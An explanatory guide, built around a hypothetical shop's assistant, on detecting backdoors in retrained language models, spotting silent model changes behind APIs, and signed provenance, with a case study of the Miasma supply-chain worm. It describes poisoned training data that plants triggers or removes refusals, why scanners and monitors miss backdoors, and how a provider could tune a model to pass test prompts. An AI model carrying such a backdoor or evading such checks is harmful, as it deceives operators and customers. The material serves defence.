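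A simpler method, comparing the two models' output probabilities, also found three of the five backdoors easily. It ranked words related to the fourth, a planted hostility to Elon Musk, much lower, and it missed the fifth, which removes refusals. No method worked in every test, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend comparing the models' weights and also their activations or outputs.

Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in these experiments. If they made up 0.125%, as in the shop's example, the strongest directions might describe only the ordinary retraining. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reported much weaker results across a wider range, from 1% to 50%. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.72, and only when given examples of backdoored training. A method based on weight differences scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.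 Update size was not a reliable sign either.

Despite these limits, the comparison can give the shop a useful list of things to test. If "kettle" appears near the top of the list after a retraining meant to improve delivery answers, an employee can send both versions of the model the same refund requests with and without the word.

### What an alarm or a clean scan tells the shop

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 checkpoints contains a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean checkpoints. For 100,000 checkpoints, the results would be:

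| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real. A second check with the same error rates would raise that share to about 89% among models flagged by both, if the two checks make independent mistakes. Two scanners that rely on the same trace would help much less. Requiring two alarms would reduce the share of backdoored models detected to 81%.

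After the same alarm, a backdoor is more likely if the shop already had reason to suspect one. If strange refunds and a group of new accounts make a backdoor 10% likely before the scan, an alarm raises the probability to about 91%.

A clean scan also lowers the risk that a model contains a backdoor. In the table, 10 of the 98,911 models that passed contain one, so passing lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. This reduction depends on the scanner detecting 90% of the backdoors that attackers use, but published detection rates mostly describe backdoors that researchers built. If the scanner catches only 10% of attackers' backdoors, a clean result lowers the risk to just 1 in 1,100.

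### Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

Mathematicians have proved that a backdoor can escape detection in some networks, and Khilar summarises two of the main results. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in certain two-layer networks so that no efficient program can detect it, even with access to all the weights. Their proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, for a class of deeper networks, even unlimited computing power would not be enough to detect a backdoor.

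These proofs rule out a scanner that works on every possible model, but they concern attackers who construct the weights themselves. An attacker who can only poison the training data has to rely on ordinary training to create the backdoor. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that if ordinary training can teach a model to recognise a trigger, the rule for recognising it is learnable, so a defender with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. Khilar's 14 successes fit this argument, but they come from small models and don't show that reconstruction is practical in large ones.

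A fraudster who sends the shop poisoned conversations can create only backdoors that the shop's own training can produce, and the shop can compare the retrained model with the previous version. The publisher of the base model could have constructed its weights in any way, so a clean scan of a downloaded model deserves less confidence than a clean scan of a weekly update.

Høyheim and colleagues point to two other responses to the impossibility results. Formal verification can prove that certain types of backdoor are absent from some networks, and other methods reduce a backdoor's effect without needing to detect it. The shop can apply the second idea outside the model by having ordinary software check every refund against the order date and the refund policy. The shop then won't pay an invalid refund, even if a hidden trigger makes the assistant promise one.

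## Detecting changes in a model that someone else runs

Suppose the shop rents its model through an API instead of running its own. It sends text and the name of a model, gets text back, and has to infer any change in the model from the replies.

A pinned version name, such as "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07", offers some protection because the provider promises to keep it attached to one model. The provider can point an alias, such as "gpt-5-mini", at a newer model at any time. In its *Changelog* entry for 24 November 2026, OpenAI said it had updated the model behind the alias "chat-latest" and would keep doing so regularly. It recommended the GPT-6.2 models for production use instead.

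Even when a customer requests a pinned model name, the configuration behind it can change. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, repeatedly sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names for two months and collected 69,600 replies. Each reply carried a "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration that served the request. The pinned name with the fewest codes returned 37, and another returned 163. The code is therefore not a stable reference, but these differences don't show that the model's answers changed, because new hardware or serving software could also change the code. OpenAI has since deprecated it. Customers therefore have to test the model's behaviour to detect changes.

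### The 2023 ChatGPT study

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 was right 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because it no longer wrote out the steps that the prompt asked for.

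*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputes the common reading of the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable, because a model's behaviour can change without a loss of capability. A model gets its capabilities mainly from its long and expensive initial training. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can stop a model from showing an ability in response to a particular prompt.

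The study's first version also used 500 numbers that were all prime. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 had switched from almost always guessing "prime" in March to almost always guessing "composite" in June, which looks like a severe loss of ability on a test containing only primes.

The 84.0% and 51.1% figures come from a later version of the study, which used equal numbers of primes and composites. They suggest that the March model did more than guess "prime". But this test included easily spotted composites, such as even numbers, while the critics had removed numbers with small factors. Both results make sense if the March model recognised the easy composites and guessed on the rest. The study is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed greatly, but weak evidence that it lost ability. Even without a loss of ability, the change would have caused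 problems for a customer whose software relied on the old behaviour.

Chen and colleagues compared versions with different dates in their names, so they didn't show that a model had changed under one name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) comes closer to showing this by comparing tests of ChatGPT-5 from October 2025 with another group's results from August, obtained through the same API name. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and in October the balance was reversed. GPT-4o's results were about the same in both rounds, so a difference in testing method is a less likely explanation. The API name for ChatGPT-5 was an alias, as Kaplan notes, so OpenAI could change the model behind it.

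### Comparing two sets of replies

A customer needs a statistical test to tell a real change in the model from chance variation in its replies. Let *P* be the distribution of replies to a set of prompts when the customer collected a reference sample, and *Q* the distribution now. The null hypothesis is *P* = *Q*.

A permutation test measures how often shuffled data would show a difference as large as the real one. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) provides an example. The researchers asked five chatbot configurations the same political questions twice a day for 30 days. On six days, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff date than usual, and its comments were about 16% longer. Of the 475,020 ways to pick six days from the 29 on which it gave a consistent date, fewer than one in 10,000 produced a difference in length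 as large as the real one.

The same study found that Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in September. Its comments were their usual length, it reported the same cutoff date, and Anthropic's published system prompt had not changed. The change was visible only in its judgments, and the cause is still unknown.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a more general test. It uses MMD, the statistic described earlier for drift in customers' messages, and scores the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same token:

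*k*(*y*, *y*′) = Σ 1{*y*ᵢ = *y*′ᵢ}.

With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation and watermarking. It could also detect fine-tuning on programming data from how a model continued Wikipedia paragraphs, so a customer doesn't have to guess what the provider trained on.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They compared each endpoint's replies with those from Meta's published weights at two common levels of numerical precision, and flagged the endpoint only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than $1. One endpoint differed from the real Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The measured distance was only moderately related to accuracy on programming tasks,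 so a difference doesn't necessarily mean worse answers.

A customer using a closed model has no published weights to compare it with, so the customer must use the model's earlier replies as the reference. The test can't reveal changes made before the customer collected those replies.

The results of a repeated benchmark are easier to interpret because they show whether the model's answers are right. However, repeating a benchmark uses many tokens and misses changes that don't affect the score. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

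### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities behind each token as well as the text, usually as logarithms (a probability of 0.61 becomes about −0.5). These numbers contain much more information than the chosen token alone. But they fluctuate slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches of varying size, so a customer can't treat every difference as a change to the model.

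Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" repeatedly and record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. For each token *i*, they average the values from the earlier requests, *a*ᵢ, and from the later ones, *b*ᵢ. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference over all *n* tokens:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

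If a token is missing from one reply's list, they give it the lowest log probability on that list.

Here is an example with three tokens and invented values, from three requests last week and three today:

| Request | "The" | "It" | "X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week, 1 | −0.50 | −1.60 | −2.20 |
| Last week, 2 | −0.52 | −1.58 | −2.16 |
| Last week, 3 | −0.48 | −1.62 | −2.24 |
| Today, 1 | −0.60 | −1.45 | −2.05 |
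| Today, 2 | −0.62 | −1.43 | −2.01 |
| Today, 3 | −0.58 | −1.47 | −2.09 |
| Average last week | −0.50 | −1.60 | −2.20 |
| Average today | −0.60 | −1.45 | −2.05 |
| Absolute difference | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The statistic is *S* = (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 3 ≈ 0.133.

The permutation test pools the six requests and splits them into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways. The real split and the same split with the groups swapped both give 0.133. The other 18 mix requests from both weeks and give at most 0.08, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%.

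With three requests per group, the p-value can never fall below 10%, however large the change. Ten per group allow 184,756 splits, so the p-value can fall to about 0.001%. In practice, a computer tries a random sample of the splits.

#### How well it works

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling altered models from unaltered ones. The costs are calculated for hourly sampling over a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

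| Method | AUROC | Cost per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The confidence intervals for the benchmark and log probability tracking overlap, so the difference in their overall accuracy could be due to chance, but their prices clearly differ. However, the $0.14 covers only one request an hour, so collecting ten requests after a change takes ten hours.

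The researchers also monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for more than four months, comparing each 24 requests with the previous 24. Hourly tests with a p-value threshold of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms a year at an endpoint that never changed, so the researchers reported a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule wouldn't detect a shift like the one in the example.

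The rule identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable because the weights are public. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints triggered an alarm, which suggests that the company's constantly changing fingerprint codes do not reliably indicate changes in behaviour.

The 37 suspected changes are unconfirmed. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier cases, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The rule for reporting a change was strict, so smaller changes probably went unreported.

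### Detecting changes from a few tokens

Most APIs don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method that needs only the text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely start of the reply.

The tie matters because of a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. If the scores of the two leading tokens differ by *d*, and no other token is likely, the model picks the first with probability

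*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)),

where *T* is the temperature. With an exact tie, *d* is zero and *p* is 50%. Suppose an update raises *d* to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, *p* rises only to 50.25%, which would take a huge sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and one of the two tokens practically disappears.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Send many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those that produce different first tokens.
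2. Send five of these border inputs 50 times each, as a reference.
3. At every check, send each of the five three times and compare the tokens with the reference.

One border input is not enough, because even if the model has not changed, three replies to an evenly tied prompt all begin with the same token 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³). If the five prompts behave independently, this happens with all five in only about 0.1% of checks.

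The method had an AUROC of 0.9 on altered open models and cost about $2.20 a year. The next-best method that needs only text reached 0.61 at the same cost. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days in a separate trial and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

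### Limits of testing from outside

Access is the main obstacle to log probability tracking. OpenRouter connects customers to many providers, but only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that responded there returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes single-token checks impossible there.

All three methods in the table had difficulty detecting changes made with a light adapter such as LoRA. In a small Qwen model, one step of LoRA training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and after 256 steps the movement was still 250 times smaller. A backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons, as in the Lazarus technique, might not affect the reply to "x" at all. A monitor that reports no change is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with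 a model.

A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. A test that averages over all replies can miss this, just as average accuracy would have missed the early stage of Anthropic's routing bug. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual replies that would be very unusual for the advertised model. A substitute model adds a few such replies, while a harmless difference in settings tends to shift all replies a little.

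An alarm shows that something changed, but not what or why. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The previous month, the monitor had reported a change at DeepInfra's endpoint for a Kimi model in almost every run, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable. Customers can't tell an update from an endpoint's usual variation if the endpoint varies constantly.

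These tests also assume that the provider isn't trying to defeat them. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider who recognises the test prompts can tune a new version to answer them as the old one did. A customer can make this harder by mixing the prompts with ordinary traffic and changing some of them regularly.

### What providers disclose

Customers would need fewer tests if providers documented their changes. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which rates nine model providers and seven companies that host other developers' models. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, change records and the retirement of old models. The nine providers scored 44.4% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

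| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offer dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Document a version that customers can pin | 5 |
| List which version each alias currently points to | 2 |
| Let outsiders match the model being served to its published evaluation | 0 |

Anthropic came closest to the last of these. It names the fixed version it evaluated, although some of its results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. A customer still has to take Anthropic's word that the API serves the evaluated version with the same system prompt and safety classifiers.

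The hosts were assessed on four criteria. Six met three of them, and Fireworks met two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

One person did all the scoring, so the totals depend on that person's judgment. To limit this, Bucknall and Abraham fixed the scoring rules in advance, linked every score to a quoted source and had a co-author audit the evidence, but nobody independently scored the providers a second time. The paper also gives both three and four as the number of providers that document behaviour changes by version. The zero in the table is more reliable than the average, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. They also propose rules for when a change should lead to a new evaluation.

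### What a customer can do

The shop should start by pinning a model version so that the provider can't move it to a new model through an alias. API customers also avoid some of the changes that a provider makes to its own products. InfoQ reports that the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 did not affect Anthropic's API.

Pinned versions expire, however. *Clarification needed*, a customer's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes a notice that four dated GPT-5 models will shut down on 10 December 2026. For three of them, that is about 16 months after the date in their names. The customer couldn't tell from the notice whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" would keep working. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises to email customers before retiring a model they are using, so the shop should have those emails sent to an address that somebody reads.

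The shop should then probe the model every hour, using log probabilities if the API returns them and border inputs if it doesn't. The probes should use the shop's own account, region and settings, since another customer may get a different configuration. They cost so little that the shop can also run them on a second provider's model, in case it has to switch providers.

Neither probe can show whether refunds or German messages are affected. For that, the shop needs a reference set of its own test cases, with the expected answers, the old model's replies and the exact settings used to produce them. It should run the set after every alarm and, before a pinned version expires, on both that version and its replacement. About 1,125 paired cases would be enough to detect the fall from 70% to 67% in the earlier example.

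The shop should begin with a null test, as with any comparison of versions. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the AI judge that scored it, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would. If the judge is also a rented model, the shop has to pin its version and check it for changes too.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that "detection alone is not governance". The shop should decide in advance which results would make it switch models, send refund requests to employees, or accept the change.

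The shop should use its contract with the provider to get information that tests don't reveal. It should ask for notice of changes to the model, system prompt, safety filters, numerical precision and routing, and for enough time to compare the old and new versions. It should also get written permission to run its tests, because six of the nine providers on the scorecard have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid it. The provider should also agree to investigate alarms and explain their cause, which Lambda and Nebius were unwilling to do for the researchers.

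## Proving where a model and its parts came from

A customer who rents a model has to trust that the provider is serving the version the customer tested. An organization that trains and runs its own assistant can check that it is running the version it tested, provided it keeps records that nobody can alter without being detected. The records it needs are hashes, digital signatures, provenance records and bills of materials.

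### What each record establishes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common one, produces 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single bit of a model's weights changes about half of the bits in the hash, and finding a different file with the same hash would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. If the file on the shop's server has the same hash as the file its engineers tested, the two files are identical. But the hash doesn't show who made the file, and an attacker who can replace a model on a download page can often replace the hash listed beside it.

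A digital signature adds an identity. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing calculates

*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(file)),

where *H* is the hash function. Anyone can then run Verify(public key, *H*(file), *s*), which succeeds only if the file is unchanged and *s* came from that private key. If a thief copies the key, the thief's signatures verify too. A faulty old model also keeps its valid signature, so the shop has to check that it received the current version.

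A provenance record is a signed statement of what an artefact was made from, by which process and when. For a new set of weights, it might identify the training job that produced them and list the hashes of the base model and dataset used. The system that writes the record can include only what it observes, so if the training job fetches an extra file unobserved, the record will omit it.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a system, with their versions and origins. When a software package is found to be malicious, the shop can search its bills in minutes to see which versions of the assistant contain it. The search won't find a component that nobody listed, and the list alone doesn't show how the components were combined.

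### One weekly version of the assistant

Suppose the shop downloads a base model, keeps a fixed copy and retrains it on the week's 200,000 rated conversations. Each step in the table produces a signed record. The hashes are made up and shortened to four characters.

| Step | Inputs | Output | Who signs the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the data | Conversations, ratings, filtering code | Snapshot a1f0 | The data system |
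| Fetch the base model | The developer's release | Base model 77c2 | The developer, if it signs its models |
| Train | a1f0, 77c2, training code, settings and reward | Weights 9e4b | The training platform |
| Compress | 9e4b, conversion software | Served weights c35d | The build platform |
| Test | c35d, test cases, system prompt | Test report | The test system and the employee who approves the release |
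| Serve | c35d, system prompt, serving software | The running assistant | The deployment system |

A hash tree is more useful than a single hash of the whole snapshot, because it lets the shop prove later that a given conversation was in the snapshot without disclosing the other 199,999. To build the tree, the shop hashes each conversation, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one value remains. Each proof needs only about 18 hashes, because 18 rounds of pairing can cover up to 2¹⁸, or 262,144, conversations.

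Before a server loads the new weights, a checker works backwards through the chain:

1. It hashes the weights on the server and gets c35d.
2. It finds the signed record with c35d as its output and verifies the signature.
3. It compares the signer, code version, branch and settings in that record with a list of permitted values that the shop wrote beforehand.
4. It takes the input hash, 9e4b, finds the record that has 9e4b as its output, and repeats the checks until it reaches the snapshot and the base model.
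5. It confirms that the test report covers c35d and that the results meet the release rules.
6. If a record is missing or doesn't match, it refuses to load the weights.

Compression can easily break the chain, because engineers often test the full-precision weights and then store them at lower precision to save money. In this example, the test report would cover 9e4b, but customers would receive c35d, whose answers may differ. The checker would catch this in step 5.

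The chain also has to cover the system prompt and the serving software, because faults like Anthropic's routing error arise outside the weights. The checker should run on a separate system under a different administrator. Otherwise, someone who takes over the training platform can also change the permitted values.

Hashing takes little time even for a very large model. At 2 gigabytes per second, a one-terabyte checkpoint like Composer's would take about eight minutes to hash, compared with five hours for Cursor's whole retraining loop. Deciding which hash values to permit and keeping that list up to date is more work.

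### The standards

Several open standards give these records a common format, so one company's checker can read another's. The in-toto framework defines the basic statement, which identifies an artefact by its hash and attaches a claim of a stated type, such as a provenance record or a test result.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its model signing specification in April 2025. A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, the tokenizer and the configuration. The developer hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so replacing the tokenizer alone makes verification fail. The developer can sign with an ordinary key or with Sigstore.

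Sigstore is a free service that lets developers sign files without guarding a key for years. A person or an automated job proves its identity to a login provider such as GitHub, which issues a short-lived token. Sigstore exchanges the token for a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, and a public log permanently records the signature. But anyone who steals the token before it expires can sign under the victim's identity.

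SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a build process protects its provenance records. Build Level 1 requires a record, and Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to produce and sign it. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't interfere with another or reach the signing key. A customer at Level 3 therefore trusts the platform instead of every developer who can influence the build, as at Level 2 (SLSA, 2026). Version 1.2 adds a Source Track, which records how a change entered the code, including who was involved and whether the required reviews took place. SLSA is also meant for teams that write software for their own company, so the shop could treat its weekly training job as a build. The levels grade the build process, so a Level 3 training job can still learn from poisoned data.

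CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats for bills of materials. CycloneDX has covered machine learning since version 1.5 in 2023, with fields for a model's architecture, training datasets and performance. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has one profile for AI models and another for datasets, with the latter including fields for how the data was collected and its known biases. Most AI-specific fields are optional, so a bill can follow the standard without listing the training data.

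Adoption of signing is partial even for ordinary software. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, reported that about 17% of the files uploaded in 2025 came with a signed attestation. Comparable figures for AI models are scarce, though Nvidia says it has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. If the developer of the shop's base model doesn't sign it, the shop can only record the hash at download. It can use the hash to detect later changes, but not to confirm that the download was genuine.

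### Why repeating the training doesn't settle the matter

For ordinary software, rebuilding from source is a stronger check than any signature. An independent party, which SLSA calls a rebuilder, compiles the same source code on its own machines and compares the result with the published file. If someone tampered with the original build, the two files will differ.

Retraining a model rarely reproduces its hash, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer keeps four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs and between types of chip. Each training step starts from the slightly different weights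 that the last one produced, so two runs without tampering end with different weights and unrelated hashes.

A repeat of Cursor's live training also can't recreate how users responded to each checkpoint. If the shop deletes a conversation at a customer's request, it will still have the snapshot's hash, but nobody will be able to retrain on the identical snapshot.

One response is to control the rounding. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh train at a higher precision than they need, round at fixed points, and give the auditor a log of how values near a rounding boundary were rounded. They reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia processor. The largest model they tested had only 117 million weights, and the auditor had to repeat all the training, which at least doubles the computing.

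A checker can save computation by rerunning only a sample of the training. In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021), the trainer saves regular checkpoints and the order of the data. The checker reruns a few stretches and accepts the proof if the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. Rerunning 1% of the steps takes about 1% of the training computation, though the checkpoints also need storage. But the checker has to tolerate small differences from rounding, and Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can exploit this tolerance to forge a proof with less computation than the training took.

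A zero-knowledge proof would close that gap by letting a checker verify that every training step followed the stated procedure, without revealing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that proving one step for a model with 10 million weights took about 15 minutes, and checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one step for an 8-billion-weight model would take about 200 hours, so the method is far from practical for weekly retraining.

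Attested hardware is the most practical option for now. The processor uses a private key installed by its manufacturer to sign a hash of the software it is about to run, so an administrator can't swap the training program without changing the signed hash. *Atlas* (2025), a framework from Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller at Intel, combines such hardware with signed records and a public log to track a model from its data through training to deployment, so it can produce evidence about a pipeline while the data and weights remain secret.

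The protected mode seems to slow models only modestly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language model queries. Training spread over many processors could slow down more because it moves more data between them. The protection also depends on who has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with such a key can sign false statements about what the hardware ran.

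### Valid provenance on Red Hat's malicious packages

Miasma is a worm that steals developers' credentials and uses them to publish more copies of itself. Its attacks in June 2026 were a large public test of signed provenance, although many accounts confuse the targets. The confirmed attack on Red Hat put malicious packages (the finished files that other people install) into npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The attack on Microsoft a few days later used a repository, which holds source code.

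Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) attributes the first attack to unauthorised changes pushed from a compromised GitHub account. Microsoft (2026) identified 32 malicious packages across more than 90 versions. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* reports 96 versions, all with valid provenance. Installing a malicious version ran a program that collected credentials for GitHub, npm and the main cloud services. These credentials may also protect a company's training data.

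The attacker didn't have to break any cryptography. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reconstructs what happened:

1. The stolen account created a temporary branch, a separate line of changes to the code, and put a counterfeit release job on it. The main branch required reviewed changes, and the attacker left it alone.
2. GitHub ran the job and gave it a genuine identity token.
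3. npm checked that the token came from the right repository and from a job with the right filename. It did not check the branch.
4. npm published the packages, and the publishing process automatically produced signed provenance records.

The maintainers could have restricted publishing to protected branches through an optional GitHub setting. BoostSecurity infers that they hadn't, because publishing from arbitrary branches worked, but it hasn't seen the configuration.

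The records were accurate. One gives the branch as "oidc-61fff775", which existed for about a second before the attacker deleted it. A checker that verified only that the package came from Red Hat's repository would have accepted it, but one that also required the release branch would have rejected it. In step 3, the shop's checker therefore compares the branch with a list of permitted values.

Red Hat removed the malicious versions and said, as of 3 June, that customers needed to take no action. It had not released its cloud console while the packages were available, and its publishing process strips out scripts that run during installation. Removing those scripts doesn't stop malware that runs when a program loads a package. In July, Microsoft (2026) described poisoned AsyncAPI packages that delivered Miasma this way.

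#### A case the branch check would have missed

Checking the branch would not have stopped an attack on TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, three weeks earlier. According to SLSA, the attacker planted code in a cache that the real release job later used. That code took the job's identity token from memory and published 84 malicious package files. Their provenance records listed the correct repository and job, and the main branch.

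The SLSA project rejects reports that these packages had valid Level 3 records, because the platform lacked the isolation that Level 3 requires and npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 forbids builds from sharing a cache in a way that lets one poison another, so a compliant platform would have blocked this route. The argument is sound for this attack, but malicious code that passes review would still go through a Level 3 build and receive an accurate record.

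Anyone watching the builds could also have noticed that packages appeared while both release jobs were running, even though both jobs failed. An alert for that combination could have shortened the exposure by hours.

Microsoft calls the provenance on packages that Miasma later republished "forged", but a signature check might not expose it. Microsoft also reports that the worm created those records through Sigstore, and if it used a stolen token, as in the TanStack attack, the signatures would verify.

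### The 73 Microsoft repositories

On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations (Constantin, 2026, *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*). OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* lists the repositories and reports that GitHub disabled them all within 105 seconds.

| Organisation | Repositories disabled | Examples |
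|---|---|---|
| Azure | 49 | The Azure Functions runtime, its deployment tool functions-action, and durabletask |
| Azure-Samples | 13 | llm-fine-tuning and rag-postgres-openai-python |
| microsoft | 10 | Durable Task for .NET, Go, Java and JavaScript |
| MicrosoftDocs | 1 | windows-driver-docs |

GitHub disabled these 73 repositories, but not all of them necessarily contained malware. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) says that the worm compromised all of them, but Microsoft's statement is narrower. According to Toulas (2026), in *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware*, the company said it had temporarily removed some repositories while investigating "potential malicious content". It restored them all after review and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded something. 404 Media's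 *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* says the exact details of the breach are unclear.

Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, describes a malicious change to the durabletask repository. The change came from a contributor's account that attackers had already used in May, and it added five files without altering the program's source code. The files ran a credential stealer when a developer opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code.

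Package provenance offered no protection here, because a developer who copies a repository doesn't install a package from npm. The change was also dated March 2020, six years before the attacker uploaded it. The author of a change can set its date to anything, so the shop should take times from a log the author doesn't control.

The shutdown also stopped companies around the world from deploying their software with functions-action. A hash fixes which version a company uses but doesn't keep that version available, so the shop should store its own copy of anything it needs for a release.

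### Authentic is not the same as safe

An artefact is authentic if it came from the source and process given in its records, and safe if using it does no harm. The malicious Red Hat packages were authentic, since Red Hat's repository and GitHub's build service produced them. An unsigned adapter from a stranger may be safe, but nobody can show where it came from.

The same applies to models. If a fraudster puts 250 poisoned conversations in the shop's weekly data, the data system will hash them into snapshot a1f0, the training platform will accurately record that it used a1f0, and every signature will verify. A base model with a backdoor can also carry its developer's genuine signature.

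Signing is still worthwhile because it removes some of the attacker's options. AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance* points to an earlier attack on Axios, another JavaScript library. The attacker used a stolen token to upload malicious versions by hand. These lacked the provenance that genuine releases carry, so anyone who required provenance would have rejected them. The attackers who uploaded three malicious versions of Microsoft's durabletask package to PyPI in May also bypassed the normal build, and OpenSourceMalware found no matching release or build run in the repository. When users require provenance, an attacker has to take over the build itself, which is harder and leaves more traces.

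The second approval that guards against insiders also makes a stolen account less useful. npm now offers staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. BoostSecurity says this would have stopped the automated Red Hat releases, but maintainers have to turn it on. At the shop, the employee who approves a test report should likewise use a separate login.

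Signed records also let the shop undo damage. Suppose it discovers in March that 20 customer accounts belonged to a fraudster. The snapshots show which weekly versions were trained on those accounts' conversations, and the training records show which later versions started from the affected weights. The shop can then go back to the last checkpoint that predates those conversations and retrain without them.

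## Monitoring components between releases, and acting on an alarm

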